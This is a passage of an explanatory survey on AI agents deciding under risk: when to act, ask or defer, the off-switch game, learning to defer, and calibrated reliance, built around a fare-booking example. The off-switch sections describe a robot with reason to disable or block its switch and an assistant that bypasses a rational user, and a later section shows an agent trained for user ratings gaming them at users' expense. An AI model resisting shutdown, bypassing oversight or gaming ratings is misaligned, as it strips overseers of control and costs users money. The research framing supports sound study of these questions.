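where the sum runs over every possible type θ̃. Suppose the agent gives the cautious type a probability of 10% and proposes Fare B, and the traveller switches to A before the agent pays. If cautious travellers do this 90% of the time and the others 5%, the probability of the cautious type rises to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.045), or two thirds. The agent should therefore propose A next time.

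The agent's proposals also affect what it can learn. Suppose travellers find stepping in to override a proposal as bad as paying $60. A cautious traveller will still reject B, which is $150 worse for them than A. The other type will accept A, because switching to B would save them only $50. An agent that keeps proposing A to this second type never learns which type they are, and costs them $500 over ten trips. Proposing B first costs a cautious traveller the equivalent of $60, once. If travellers react this reliably, an agent that averages over types should start with B unless it is at least 89% sure that the traveller is cautious. A worst-case agent never proposes B, because that would raise a cautious traveller's total cost over ten trips from $4,000 to $4,060.

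The traveller can also solve the problem. Someone who expects to make ten such trips should reject the first A, because $60 of trouble now saves $500 in all. This works only if the agent learns from the rejection.

Capponi and colleagues use a self-driving taxi as their example. One route has a mean cost of 30 and a variance of 400, and the other has a mean of 35 and a variance of 100. Passengers score each route by its mean plus θ times its variance, and prefer the lower score. A passenger with θ = 0.01 scores the routes at 34 and 36 and prefers the first, while one with θ = 0.05 scores them at 50 and 40 and prefers the second. The routes are the same until the third step, so the passenger has no reason to go to the trouble of giving an instruction before then. At the fork, one instruction reveals the passenger's type, and the taxi needs no further help. Only one of the two types needs to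 give an instruction, because the taxi can infer the other from silence.

### Equilibrium and the coordinator

Capponi and colleagues call a set of strategies and beliefs a risk-sensitive Bayesian equilibrium if it meets three conditions:

- No type of person can lower their own score, ρ_θ(C), by changing strategy while the machine keeps to its own.
- The machine can't lower its combined score, ρ_M(ρ_θ(C)), by changing strategy while the person keeps to theirs.
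- The machine's beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

To find an equilibrium, they again use an imaginary coordinator who doesn't know the person's type. The coordinator picks one strategy for the machine and one for each type of person to minimise the machine's combined score. Their theorem is that any solution to this problem is an equilibrium. The machine's condition holds because the coordinator has the same objective as the machine. For the person, they argue that if some type could do better with another strategy, the coordinator could have lowered the combined score by choosing that strategy.

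That last step isn't always valid. The axiom it relies on guarantees that the combined score won't rise when one type does better, but the score may stay the same. Suppose travellers can switch fares freely, and the agent considers only the worst-served type. The cautious traveller takes fare A, at $400. The worst score is then $400 whether the other traveller takes A or the $350 fare B. The agent may therefore tell both to take A, but the second traveller would rather switch to B, so this isn't an equilibrium. The theorem holds when the agent averages over types that all have some probability. A more cautious agent needs an extra rule for choosing between tied plans.

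### Why shared aims become a strategic game

The same example shows how the machine and the traveller can disagree even though both want the traveller's trip to go well. If the machine knows the traveller's type, both minimise the same score, so they agree. If the machine is uncertain but averages over types, anything that helps one type without harming another also improves the machine's score. But a machine that is cautious about types gives extra weight to the people it might serve worst, while the traveller cares only about their own trip.

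Suppose a traveller who minimises mean cost has chosen B nine times in a row. Cautious people occasionally choose B by mistake, so the agent's probability that the traveller is cautious is now tiny but not zero, and a worst-case agent still proposes A. That proposal is correct under its worst-case criterion, but the traveller is still right to override it. The traveller may also start to exaggerate, claiming to enjoy risk to offset the agent's caution. If the agent expects exaggeration, it will discount what honest travellers tell it. A developer can avoid much of this by telling users how cautious the agent is about misjudging them and letting them settle the matter with a clear instruction.

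### The taxi simulation

Capponi and colleagues simulated a taxi with a passenger whose risk parameter θ was 0.01, 0.1 or 0.2. They measured regret, the extra risk-adjusted cost compared with a taxi given θ from the start. A taxi that ignored risk had the highest regret. One that planned for the average θ, without passenger input, did better. One that let the passenger override it and learned from the overrides did best at every starting belief they tried.

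Planning for the average worked well when the likely types were close together. If θ was almost certainly 0.1 or 0.2, the taxi planned for 0.15, which suited both fairly well. But when all three types were equally likely, it planned for about 0.103, which is far from both 0.01 and 0.2.

The interactive taxi's win is unsurprising because its passenger could always stay silent. The simulation shows how much a passenger might help on one small map. It had no real passengers, who might misjudge a route or not bother to intervene. It also averaged regret over the passenger types, so it gives no evidence about a taxi that is cautious about which type of passenger it has. Capponi and colleagues also leave to later work how to plan with risk measures that can't be split into stages.

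### Working with unfamiliar partners

An agent may know what its partner wants and still not know whether the partner will do their share. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, train agents to be cautious about exactly this. If q is the partner's usual behaviour, the agent values its own strategy x at

minimum over p of [U(x, p) + (1/τ) × KL(p, q)]

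where U is the agent's expected utility, p is some other way the partner might behave, and KL measures how far p is from q. A larger τ makes the agent guard against larger departures. This is a form of the variational preferences described for ambiguity, and it works out to the certainty equivalent under constant absolute risk aversion, applied only to what the partner does.

In one example, two players each decide whether to work. Both get 1 if at least one of them works, and a player who works loses 0.4. Suppose a player thinks the other will work with probability 0.9. Relying on the other is worth 0.9 on average, while working guarantees 0.6, so a risk-neutral player doesn't work. Once the player's risk aversion, τ, is above about 3.4, relying on the other is worth less than 0.6 to that player, who therefore works.

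Qu and colleagues prove that in two-player symmetric games of this kind, enough strategic risk aversion rules out any given degree of free-riding. In another class of games, the shared reward rises steadily with τ. They call these "free-lunch" theorems, but the name slightly overstates the benefit, because the players also put in more effort, and beyond some point their overall utility falls.

The method for training such agents replaces each agent's partner with an adversary that tries to lower the agent's score but is penalised for straying from the real partner's behaviour. In a simple cooking game, standard training always produced a pair in which one agent avoided moving and let the other do the work. When two agents that had learned to avoid moving were paired, they failed. With the new method, both agents shared the work, and they did as well with unfamiliar partners as with familiar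 ones. In a game of tag, agents trained with the new method did slightly worse in training but much better with new partners and opponents.

The researchers also trained small language models to solve school mathematics problems in pairs. When models that had not trained together worked as a pair, the share of problems that both got right was 3% to 19% higher than with standard training. In the best case it rose from 71% to 85%.

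All the partners were programs, and Qu and colleagues leave studies with human partners to future research. The idea should carry over to a person who may get distracted or stop halfway. But an agent that guards against the person doing nothing may also take over work the person wanted to do, and none of these tests would reveal that.

### How far partners compromise

Sometimes both partners bear the result, and neither partner's attitude to risk should settle the decision alone. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, compared how people and language models make such decisions. Players foraged at one of nine numbered locations, where a higher number meant more food and a greater risk of a predator. After 120 rounds alone, they played 60 rounds in pairs. Each partner chose a location, the pair foraged at the midpoint, and they shared the result equally.

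The researchers compared 764 people with 800 agents built on one model, Llama-3.3-70B, with instructions that made them cautious, neutral or bold. In both groups, partners moved towards each other. The researchers measured how much each player took the other into account by fitting a weight that is 0 for someone who ignores their partner and 1 for someone who goes wherever they expect the partner to go. The weight averaged 0.34 for people and 0.21 for the agents, and was zero or negative for 42% of the agents.

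People and agents also reached their compromises differently. Among people, the bolder partner conceded more, moving about 0.54 of a location compared with 0.34 for the cautious partner. Among the agents, the cautious partner conceded more, moving 0.67 compared with 0.36 for the bold one. People also responded to their partner's latest move, while the agents showed no detectable response. Such an agent might therefore accept a person's concession without making one in return.

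That remains a guess, because the study tested no mixed pairs of a person and an AI agent. It also covered only one model, and the instructions about risk may have made the agents more rigid. A developer whose agent shares risks with people should test it in mixed pairs and check each round, because two partners can settle on a middle level of risk even if only one keeps giving way.

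## Deciding when to act, ask or hand the decision back

An agent that is unsure which fare to book can ask the traveller a question or leave the whole choice to them. Both take up the traveller's time, and answering ten questions about a flight can take as long as booking it without the agent. The agent therefore needs a way to tell which questions are worth asking.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose the agent could find out before booking whether the meeting will move. It would buy Fare B for $250 if the meeting stays and Fare A for $400 if it moves, at an expected cost of 0.8 × $250 + 0.2 × $400 = $280. Without the answer, a user who minimises expected cost would choose Fare B, at $350. The answer therefore saves $70 on average, and the agent should ask if the user would accept the interruption for that saving.

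Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the general rule to agents built on language models. If b stands for the agent's beliefs and V(b) for the expected utility of the best action given those beliefs, the value of a question q is

VoI(q) = Σ P(y)V(b_y) − V(b)

where the sum covers every possible answer y, and b_y is what the agent would believe after hearing it. The agent subtracts the cost of each question from its value and asks the one with the highest positive result. If no question has a positive result, it acts.

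Even an informative answer doesn't help the agent decide if it can't change the action. Suppose the traveller can only guess whether the meeting will move, and guesses right with probability r whether or not it does. Following the guess saves $190r − $120 on average compared with always booking B. That is $51 if r is 90% and $13 if r is 70%. If r is below about 63%, the agent should book B whatever the traveller says, so it shouldn't ask.

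Many agents instead ask whenever their confidence drops below a fixed threshold, which ignores the stakes. If every fare cost a tenth as much, the agent would be just as unsure about the meeting, but the answer would be worth only $7. Dong and colleagues compared the two approaches on guessing games, medical diagnosis, online shopping and a choice among three flights. In the flight task, the agent had seen five of the traveller's earlier choices. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

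Estimating what a question is worth requires decent probabilities, which the language model has to supply. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline based only on how many steps the agent had taken. A developer should therefore check the agent's calibration before relying on these estimates.

The calculation also helps the agent choose between questions. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the traveller is the cautious type described earlier, who gives CVaR half the weight. Learning the traveller's type is worth $37.50 on average, while learning whether the meeting will move is worth $105. Once the agent knows whether the meeting will move, it doesn't need to ask about risk, because both types want B if the meeting stays and A if it moves.

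### Why more caution doesn't always mean more questions

A cautious user may want more questions, but only up to a point. The table gives the value of knowing whether the meeting will move, for users who put different weights on the average cost of the worst 20% of cases.

| Weight on CVaR | Best score without the answer | Score with the answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $350 (B) | $280 | $70 |
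| 1/8 | $400 (A and B tie) | $295 | $105 |
| 1/2 | $400 (A) | $340 | $60 |
| 1 | $400 (A) | $400 | $0 |

As long as the agent would otherwise book B, the answer protects the user from a $750 bill, and more cautious users value that protection more. If the user is more cautious than at the point where the fares tie, the agent would book A anyway, so the answer offers only a chance to save $150. That chance matters less to someone who cares mainly about the worst cases, and at a weight of 1 it doesn't matter at all, because the worst fifth of cases still costs $400. If asking cost the equivalent of $65, the agent should ask a user who is neutral about risk but not one with a weight of 1/2. Expected utility with constant absolute risk aversion gives the same pattern, with the value of the answer peaking at about $116 where the fares tie and then declining towards zero.

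Higher stakes can also make asking pointless. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, consider an agent about to ship something to an address it stored sixty days ago. They prove that, as the loss from a mistake grows, the best decision can change from shipping at once, to checking the address, to declining to ship, without checking first.

Suppose the address for a delivery has a 10% chance of being wrong, declining to ship costs $20, and a check costs $2 and is right 90% of the time. The agent should ship at once if a wrong delivery would cost less than about $62, and check first if it would cost between $62 and about $1,440. Above that it should decline, because an address that passed the check would still have a 1.2% chance of being wrong. A check stays worthwhile at any stakes only if it is cheap and perfectly reliable.

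### The off-switch game

An agent can let the person decide, rather than asking a question and then deciding itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when the agent gains by doing so. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to a person, U, which may be negative. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

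A person who knows U and chooses well allows the action only if U is positive. Waiting is therefore at least as good as either alternative:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Proposing an action and letting the person refuse is strictly better than acting at once if the agent thinks the action could either help or harm that person. Suppose Fare A is the default and the agent is considering Fare B. B is $50 better than A for a traveller who minimises mean cost, but $150 worse for a cautious traveller. If there is a 20% chance that the traveller is cautious, booking B at once is worth 0.8 × $50 − 0.2 × $150 = $10. Proposing B is worth 0.8 × $50 = $40, because a cautious traveller will refuse it and keep A.

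The game addresses an old worry about powerful machines, that a robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch because it can't achieve the goal while it is off. A robot has a reason to leave the switch alone if it is trying to serve a person and knows it may have misjudged what they want.

This argument depends on the person choosing well. If the traveller gives the wrong answer with probability e, proposing B is worth $40 − $70e, which beats booking it at once only if e is below about 43%. If the agent is 98% sure that the traveller isn't cautious, e has to be below about 6%. If it is completely sure, any chance of a mistake makes booking at once the better choice.

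When the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the gain from waiting is

σ²E[π′] − |μ|P(C)

Here π′ is how quickly the person's chance of allowing the action rises with U, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because people tend to overrule it when it is wrong. The second is what it would lose if they overruled it at random. The paper's example of a person who shouldn't have the switch is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. It is clear what the car should do, but the toddler can't judge whether the car is doing it.

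*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result. When the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra doubt made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. They also assume that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot that could learn about U another way might gain by blocking the switch, learning more and then deciding for itself.

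### When the agent knows something the person doesn't

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

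| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crash) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, which gives an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and waits only with the newer code, even though it then bypasses a perfectly rational user half the time.

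If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user could decide correctly in every case, for an average of 2. An agent that hands over a decision should therefore include the relevant facts. But Garber and colleagues also found that giving the person some more information, or letting the two exchange a limited message, can make the best agent defer less often, though it never lowers the best result the two can reach together. Their model doesn't count the demands on the person's attention, which favours deferring.

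*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds penalties for asking and for checking. In its simplest case, the agent should ask only when it has seen a warning sign, so that the person can infer from a request that something may be wrong. If the agent also asked when all was well, the person couldn't tell the two situations apart and might stop a good action.

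### Handing over to whoever will do better

A model that classifies X-rays or moderates posts can pass some cases to a human expert. The obvious rule is to pass on the cases about which the model is unsure, but these may be even harder for the expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that, to make the fewest errors, the system should hand over a case when

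P(the expert is right) ≥ P(the model's best answer is right)

with both probabilities estimated for that case. If the model is only 60% sure and the expert would be right half the time, the model should decide. If the model is 95% sure and the expert would be right 99% of the time, the expert should decide, unless the extra accuracy isn't worth their time. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that passes control to a human only when it expects the human to drive better.

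In learned deferral, a system uses past cases that include an expert's answers to learn when to hand a decision to that expert. Mozannar and Sontag train the model and the hand-over rule together, which lets the model specialise. In their illustration, a simple model trained alone to classify two groups of cases will probably do badly on both. If the expert handles the larger group perfectly, the model can specialise in the smaller one.

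However, an expert's accuracy can change within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. A rule based on their average accuracy would hand over too many cases when they are tired. The paper's method instead estimates an expert's current accuracy from their results on recent cases. It beat standard learned deferral on images, chest X-rays and hate speech, though the experts in the tests were simulated. A system that stops handing over cases gets no new data on the expert's accuracy, so it may not detect that they have recovered after lunch.

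Handing over the whole decision can also waste information the model has. In an example from *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025), a case belongs to one of four equally likely categories, and two features together determine which one. The model has one feature and the expert has the other, so each alone is right half the time. No rule for choosing between them can do better, but a model that gets the expert's input and combines it with its own can be right every time.

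The fare example has the same structure. A traveller whose guesses about the meeting are right 60% of the time would pay $6 more on average by acting on them than by always taking Fare B. An agent that only asks for the guess can ignore it. Handing over the decision makes more sense when it depends mostly on things the traveller knows and can't easily explain.

### Asking before it is too late

Knowing whether the meeting will move is worth $70 before the agent buys Fare B. It is worth nothing afterwards, because if the meeting moves, the traveller will need a $500 ticket whatever the agent learns. An agent can often act before asking when the action is easy to undo. If the airline allowed free cancellation for a day, for example, the agent could buy Fare B at once, ask about the meeting, and still switch to Fare A.

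Sometimes the agent should wait before acting or asking. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) treats staying silent as a choice alongside asking, assisting and acting, because it keeps the other options open. If the client will confirm the date tomorrow, waiting is worth $70 minus the overnight fare increase the agent expects.

In longer tasks, an agent can commit itself without making any single irreversible move. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe an agent that spends 30 actions on a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar ones. If C(t) is the share of work up to time t that depended on the missing information, they argue that

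value at t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

because the agent can't recover that work. To test how quickly the value falls, they removed a piece of information from 84 task descriptions and supplied it partway through, in more than 6,000 runs with four models. The table gives results for one set of short tasks with software tools, as the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| When the information arrived | Goal was missing | Source of data was missing |
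|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the task | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

About three quarters of the benefit of learning the goal disappeared between 10% and 30% of the way through the task. Most of the benefit of learning about the data had also gone by 30%, although Gulati and colleagues conclude that questions about data can wait until about halfway. On their code-repair tasks, learning the goal 90% of the way through still gave a success rate of 71%, compared with 46% without it. This contradicts their warning that information arriving after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than if it had never asked. On simulated office work, learning the goal made no clear difference at any point. Each column of the table covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task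 and model, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general advice to settle the goal first.

When the researchers let models from late 2025 decide for themselves, the models rarely asked that early. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

But an agent can't ask everything at the start, because some gaps in its information show up only once it is working. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, hid three to five pieces of necessary information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, and 11% when it had only the task description. A sensible agent confirms the goal first, then asks other questions as they come up, before doing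 the work that depends on the answers.

### Several agents and one person

Someone who runs several agents at once can't answer all their questions immediately. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation. Each agent lacks one piece of information, which may or may not be in its records. In each period, the agent can search for that information or do work that doesn't depend on it, and it can submit a question at any time. The person is available in each period with probability a, and then answers at most one question. Delays, searches, interruptions and answers each carry a penalty.

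For a single agent with no other work left, the best policy has two thresholds. Before asking, the agent searches until a certain number of searches have failed. After asking, it keeps searching while the person is away, as long as

q(k)(η + w/a) > c

where q(k) is the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures, η is the cost of an answer, w is the cost of each period of delay and c is the cost of a search. A successful search saves both the answer and the expected wait of 1/a periods, and the agent can then withdraw its question.

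In one example, an agent waiting for an answer stops searching after five failures. If the penalty for interrupting the person is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. If the penalty is 8, it should ask only after three searches have failed.

Having other useful work can be a reason for an agent to ask sooner, because it can do that work while the person answers. An agent with nothing else to do loses little by searching first. In another example, adding one unit of work changes the agent's best first step from searching to asking, and raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. Letting agents withdraw questions can also increase the number of answers people give while reducing the overall loss. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses someone's time.

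Wang and colleagues prove that when one person answers questions from several agents, no rule that ranks each question by its own urgency is always best. In their counterexample, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in its records. Task B is less urgent and its agent has a 10% chance, while task C's agent has no chance. The person should answer A first if only A and B are waiting, but B first if C is waiting too, because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime and leave the person free for C.

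Computing the best policy for many tasks takes too long, so Wang and colleagues propose an approximation, the Pairwise Coordination Policy. For each pair of tasks, it calculates how much greater their combined loss is when they share a person than when each has its own. Suppose two agents can only wait for answers, each period of delay adds a loss of 4 for one task and 1 for the other, and the person is available half the time. The less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so sharing adds a loss of 2. The policy adds these pairwise losses to the loss from each task on its own and picks the plan with the lowest estimated total.

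On 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, the policy's cost averaged 0.07% above the optimum and was 1.87% above it in the worst case. Its cost was 18% lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task, and 29% lower than that of searching once before each question. Its advantage over a version that ignored the competition for the person's time was only about 1%, so someone with three agents can probably ignore that competition too. In a separate set of simulations, the advantage reached 12% with 48 tasks.

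These results assume that every answer and every successful search is correct, that the agent never acts on a guess, and that the system has the correct probabilities for everything. When the researchers gave the policy wrong estimates, it stayed within 1% of the optimum on average, but was 10% worse in one case. The model also allows only one question per period, while people tend to answer several in one sitting. A trial in which language models did the work also showed savings, but it used a scripted person and only ten sets of tasks in each condition.

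### A checklist for the agent

1. *Settle the goal first.* A wrong goal can spoil everything that follows.
2. *Drop questions that can't change the action.* If every plausible answer leads to the same fare, book it.
3. *Compare the rest with the cost of interrupting.* Use this user's attitude to risk and the actual stakes, not a fixed level of confidence.
4. *Find out whether the action can be undone.* If undoing it is cheap, act and tell the user. Otherwise, ask before committing.
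5. *Search while waiting.* If the records may hold the answer, keep looking and withdraw the question if it turns up.
6. *Hand over the decision only to someone likely to do better now.* Include the facts they need, and if each side knows something different, combine them.
7. *Decline if the remaining risk is too high.* Another check won't help if even a good result would leave too much danger.
8. *Don't treat a guess as permission.* Tang and colleagues keep what a user has authorised separate from what the agent thinks they would allow. Where the agent needs consent and has no standing permission, it must ask even if it is almost sure of the answer.

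### Signs of asking too much or too little

Trinh and colleagues measure the share of an agent's questions that are relevant and the share of the gaps in its information that it asks about. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four gaps out of five does well on the second measure but badly on the first. In their database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps, though 55% of its questions were relevant. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59% of the gaps, but only 36% of its questions were relevant. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, yet it completed 39% of the tasks when it had to work out what to ask, compared with 91% when it had all the information. Newer models may do better, and the researchers found that training improved a smaller model's questions.

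Outside a test, nobody has a list of the gaps, so a developer has to look for indirect signs.

| What to look at | Asking too much | Asking too little |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the answers | They almost never change what the agent does | Nearly every answer changes it, so the agent is probably skipping less obvious questions |
| Timing | It asks before looking at records it already has | It asks after it has paid or done most of the work |
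| Stakes | It asks as often about a $5 choice as about a $500 one | It takes irreversible steps on assumptions it never mentioned |
| The user's response | They approve everything within seconds | They often undo or redo the agent's work |

The first row needs care because, in the fare example, the answer changes the booking only one time in five but is still worth $70.

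## Helping people rely on the agent as much as it deserves

A traveller who approves every booking within seconds may have good reason to, or may have stopped checking. Trust is a person's belief about how well the agent will do. Reliance is whether the person accepts, checks or overrides its advice or work. People's reliance often doesn't match their trust. A traveller in a hurry may accept a booking from an agent they distrust. Another may override an agent they trust because their employer bans non-refundable fares.

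### A test of good reliance

Researchers commonly say that people rely on an AI appropriately if they accept its correct advice and reject its wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this measure to compare people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. The two groups together rejected correct advice 947 times and switched to wrong advice 163 times.

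Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this measure mixes up different mistakes. It also counts a near toss-up and an obvious blunder as equally bad. Their alternative looks at how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and compares four average scores:

- *R₀, the baseline:* the better of always following the AI and always following one's own judgement.
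- *R, the benchmark:* the score of an ideal chooser who has the same information and picks, case by case, whichever of the two has the higher expected payoff.
- *Rₘ:* the best score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the person did, but in the cases where its advantage is greatest.
- *B:* the person's own score.

The loss then splits into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

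discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too much or too little, and discrimination loss from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose that on 100 trips the agent recommends Fare B and the traveller, who cares only about expected cost, would otherwise have bought Fare A. On 60 trips the client is an existing one, the meeting has a 10% chance of moving, and B saves $100 on average. On the other 40 the client is new, the meeting has a 40% chance of moving, and B costs $50 more on average. The traveller can see which clients are new.

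| Who decides | Trips on which B is bought | Expected saving over always buying A |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller ignores the agent | 0 | $0 |
| Traveller always follows the agent (R₀) | 100 | $4,000 |
| Ideal chooser (R) | 60, all with old clients | $6,000 |
| Ideal chooser who must follow the agent 70 times (Rₘ) | 60 with old clients, 10 with new | $5,500 |
| Actual traveller (B) | 55 with old clients, 15 with new | $4,750 |

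Good judgement could add $2,000 to the baseline. This traveller loses $500 of that (25%) by relying too much and $750 (37.5%) by failing to tell good advice from bad. Someone who followed the agent on 60 trips picked at random would have no reliance loss but would save only about $2,400.

The common measure would count about 30 mistakes for the ideal chooser, who makes none. About six of the 60 meetings with old clients will move, and these count as accepting wrong advice. About 24 of the 40 meetings with new clients will stay, and these count as rejecting correct advice.

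Guo and colleagues applied their test to three earlier experiments. In one, people answered law school admission test questions with an AI's help. They followed the AI too often, but this caused little loss. Most of their loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions, so the researchers suggest explanations that help people spot the AI's likely errors rather than explanations that change their overall trust in it. In another, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even someone who chose ideally between the two would have gained almost nothing from human judgement. In the third, on predicting re-arrest, people who made their own judgement before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

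*Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly distinguishes between people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and their general readiness to take it. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis which found that people working with an AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone.

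The test covers only a choice between two recommendations, while a traveller might pick a third fare. The benchmark is also hard to estimate when every case is different, and the payoffs must reflect the user's own attitude to risk. In a pension experiment, *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 81% of participants revised their portfolios after seeing an AI's recommendation. Aggressive recommendations led people to take more risk for a higher expected return, with no detectable improvement in risk-adjusted performance. A test that scored only returns would count following such recommendations as good reliance, even for a cautious saver.

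### How people learn what an AI can do

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how people's beliefs about an AI change with experience. In the study, 240 adults in the United States did three tasks of ten trials each with a simulated assistant. The assistant was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. In each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

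Under Bayes' rule, a person's estimate should change after trial t by

(f − m) / (n + t)

where f is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and m is the Bayesian estimate before the trial. The number n shows how firmly the person held their starting belief, expressed as a number of earlier observations. If someone starts at 50% and n is 4, one correct answer should raise their estimate by 0.5/5, or 10 percentage points. Participants moved in the right direction, but only 0.52 times as far on average, which would be about 5 points here.

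The researchers calculated n from what participants said they would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong one. People therefore moved about half as far as their own predictions implied. Random errors in those predictions could explain some of the gap, because they would make people look less responsive than they were. Other ways of handling inconsistent answers gave similar results, from 0.47 to 0.49.

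Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Someone who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher started the next one 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational standard. That seems too strict, because an assistant's skill at one task is usually some evidence about its skill at another, although in this study it was misleading. Trust still varied by task in *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), where 20 students who used a real agent trusted it least when it had to send an email.

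These beliefs predicted delegation. The odds of letting the AI answer were about 21% higher when people's estimate was 10 points higher, holding self-confidence constant, and about 14% lower when their self-confidence was 10 points higher, holding the estimate constant. People whose beliefs lag behind the evidence will therefore keep relying too much on an agent that has got worse, or too little on one that has improved. Ellis and Huang's subjects also often chose the wrong agent because they misjudged which would do better for them.

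### Judging a booking by its result

In that experiment every answer was clearly right or wrong, but a good booking decision can still turn out badly. If the agent correctly buys Fare B for users who want to minimise expected cost, four in five see only a success, but one in five gets a $750 bill and may blame the agent.

Even a perfect Bayesian would take a long time to learn whether the agent's decisions are sound. Suppose a user thinks the true chance that a meeting moves is equally likely to be 20%, in which case B is right, or 35%, in which case the agent has miscalculated. Each meeting that stays multiplies the odds in the agent's favour by 0.8/0.65, or about 1.23, and each one that moves multiplies them by 0.2/0.35, or about 0.57. After ten trips with two moves, the odds are only about 1.7 to 1. To reach 20 to 1, the user would need about 55 trips, with the meeting moving on 20% of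 them.

Most people also give the result too much weight when they judge a decision. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, repeated a 1988 experiment by Baron and Hershey about a doctor who decides to perform a heart operation. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the decision 1.66 on average if the patient recovered and 0.88 if the patient died, even though the operation was riskier in the first case (an 8% risk of death, against 2%).

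Users of a bolder agent may also be quicker to change course. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) found that in a game with delayed feedback, players with a risk-seeking strategy switched more often after bad results than those with a loss-averse one, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

This creates a problem for a developer who trains an agent to maximise users' trust. Suppose a user's rating rises by one point when B saves $150, falls by five when B leads to a $750 bill, and stays the same after A. Buying B then changes the rating by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 points on average. The agent will therefore buy A for everyone, and users who want B will lose $50 a trip. Those users are unlikely to complain, because no bill shows them the saving they missed.

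The same agent would be reckless about rare disasters. If the meeting had a 1% chance of moving and a replacement ticket cost $50,000, B would have an expected cost of $750, against $400 for A. But buying B would still raise the agent's rating by 0.89 points on average, even if the disaster took ten points off. A rating scale has a lowest score, so the rating penalty can't keep growing with the loss.

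### Planning with trust as a hidden state

An agent can take trust into account without making it the goal. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built an early planner that did this. It controlled a robot arm that helped a person clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Whenever the arm reached for an object, the person could let it continue or pick the object up themselves.

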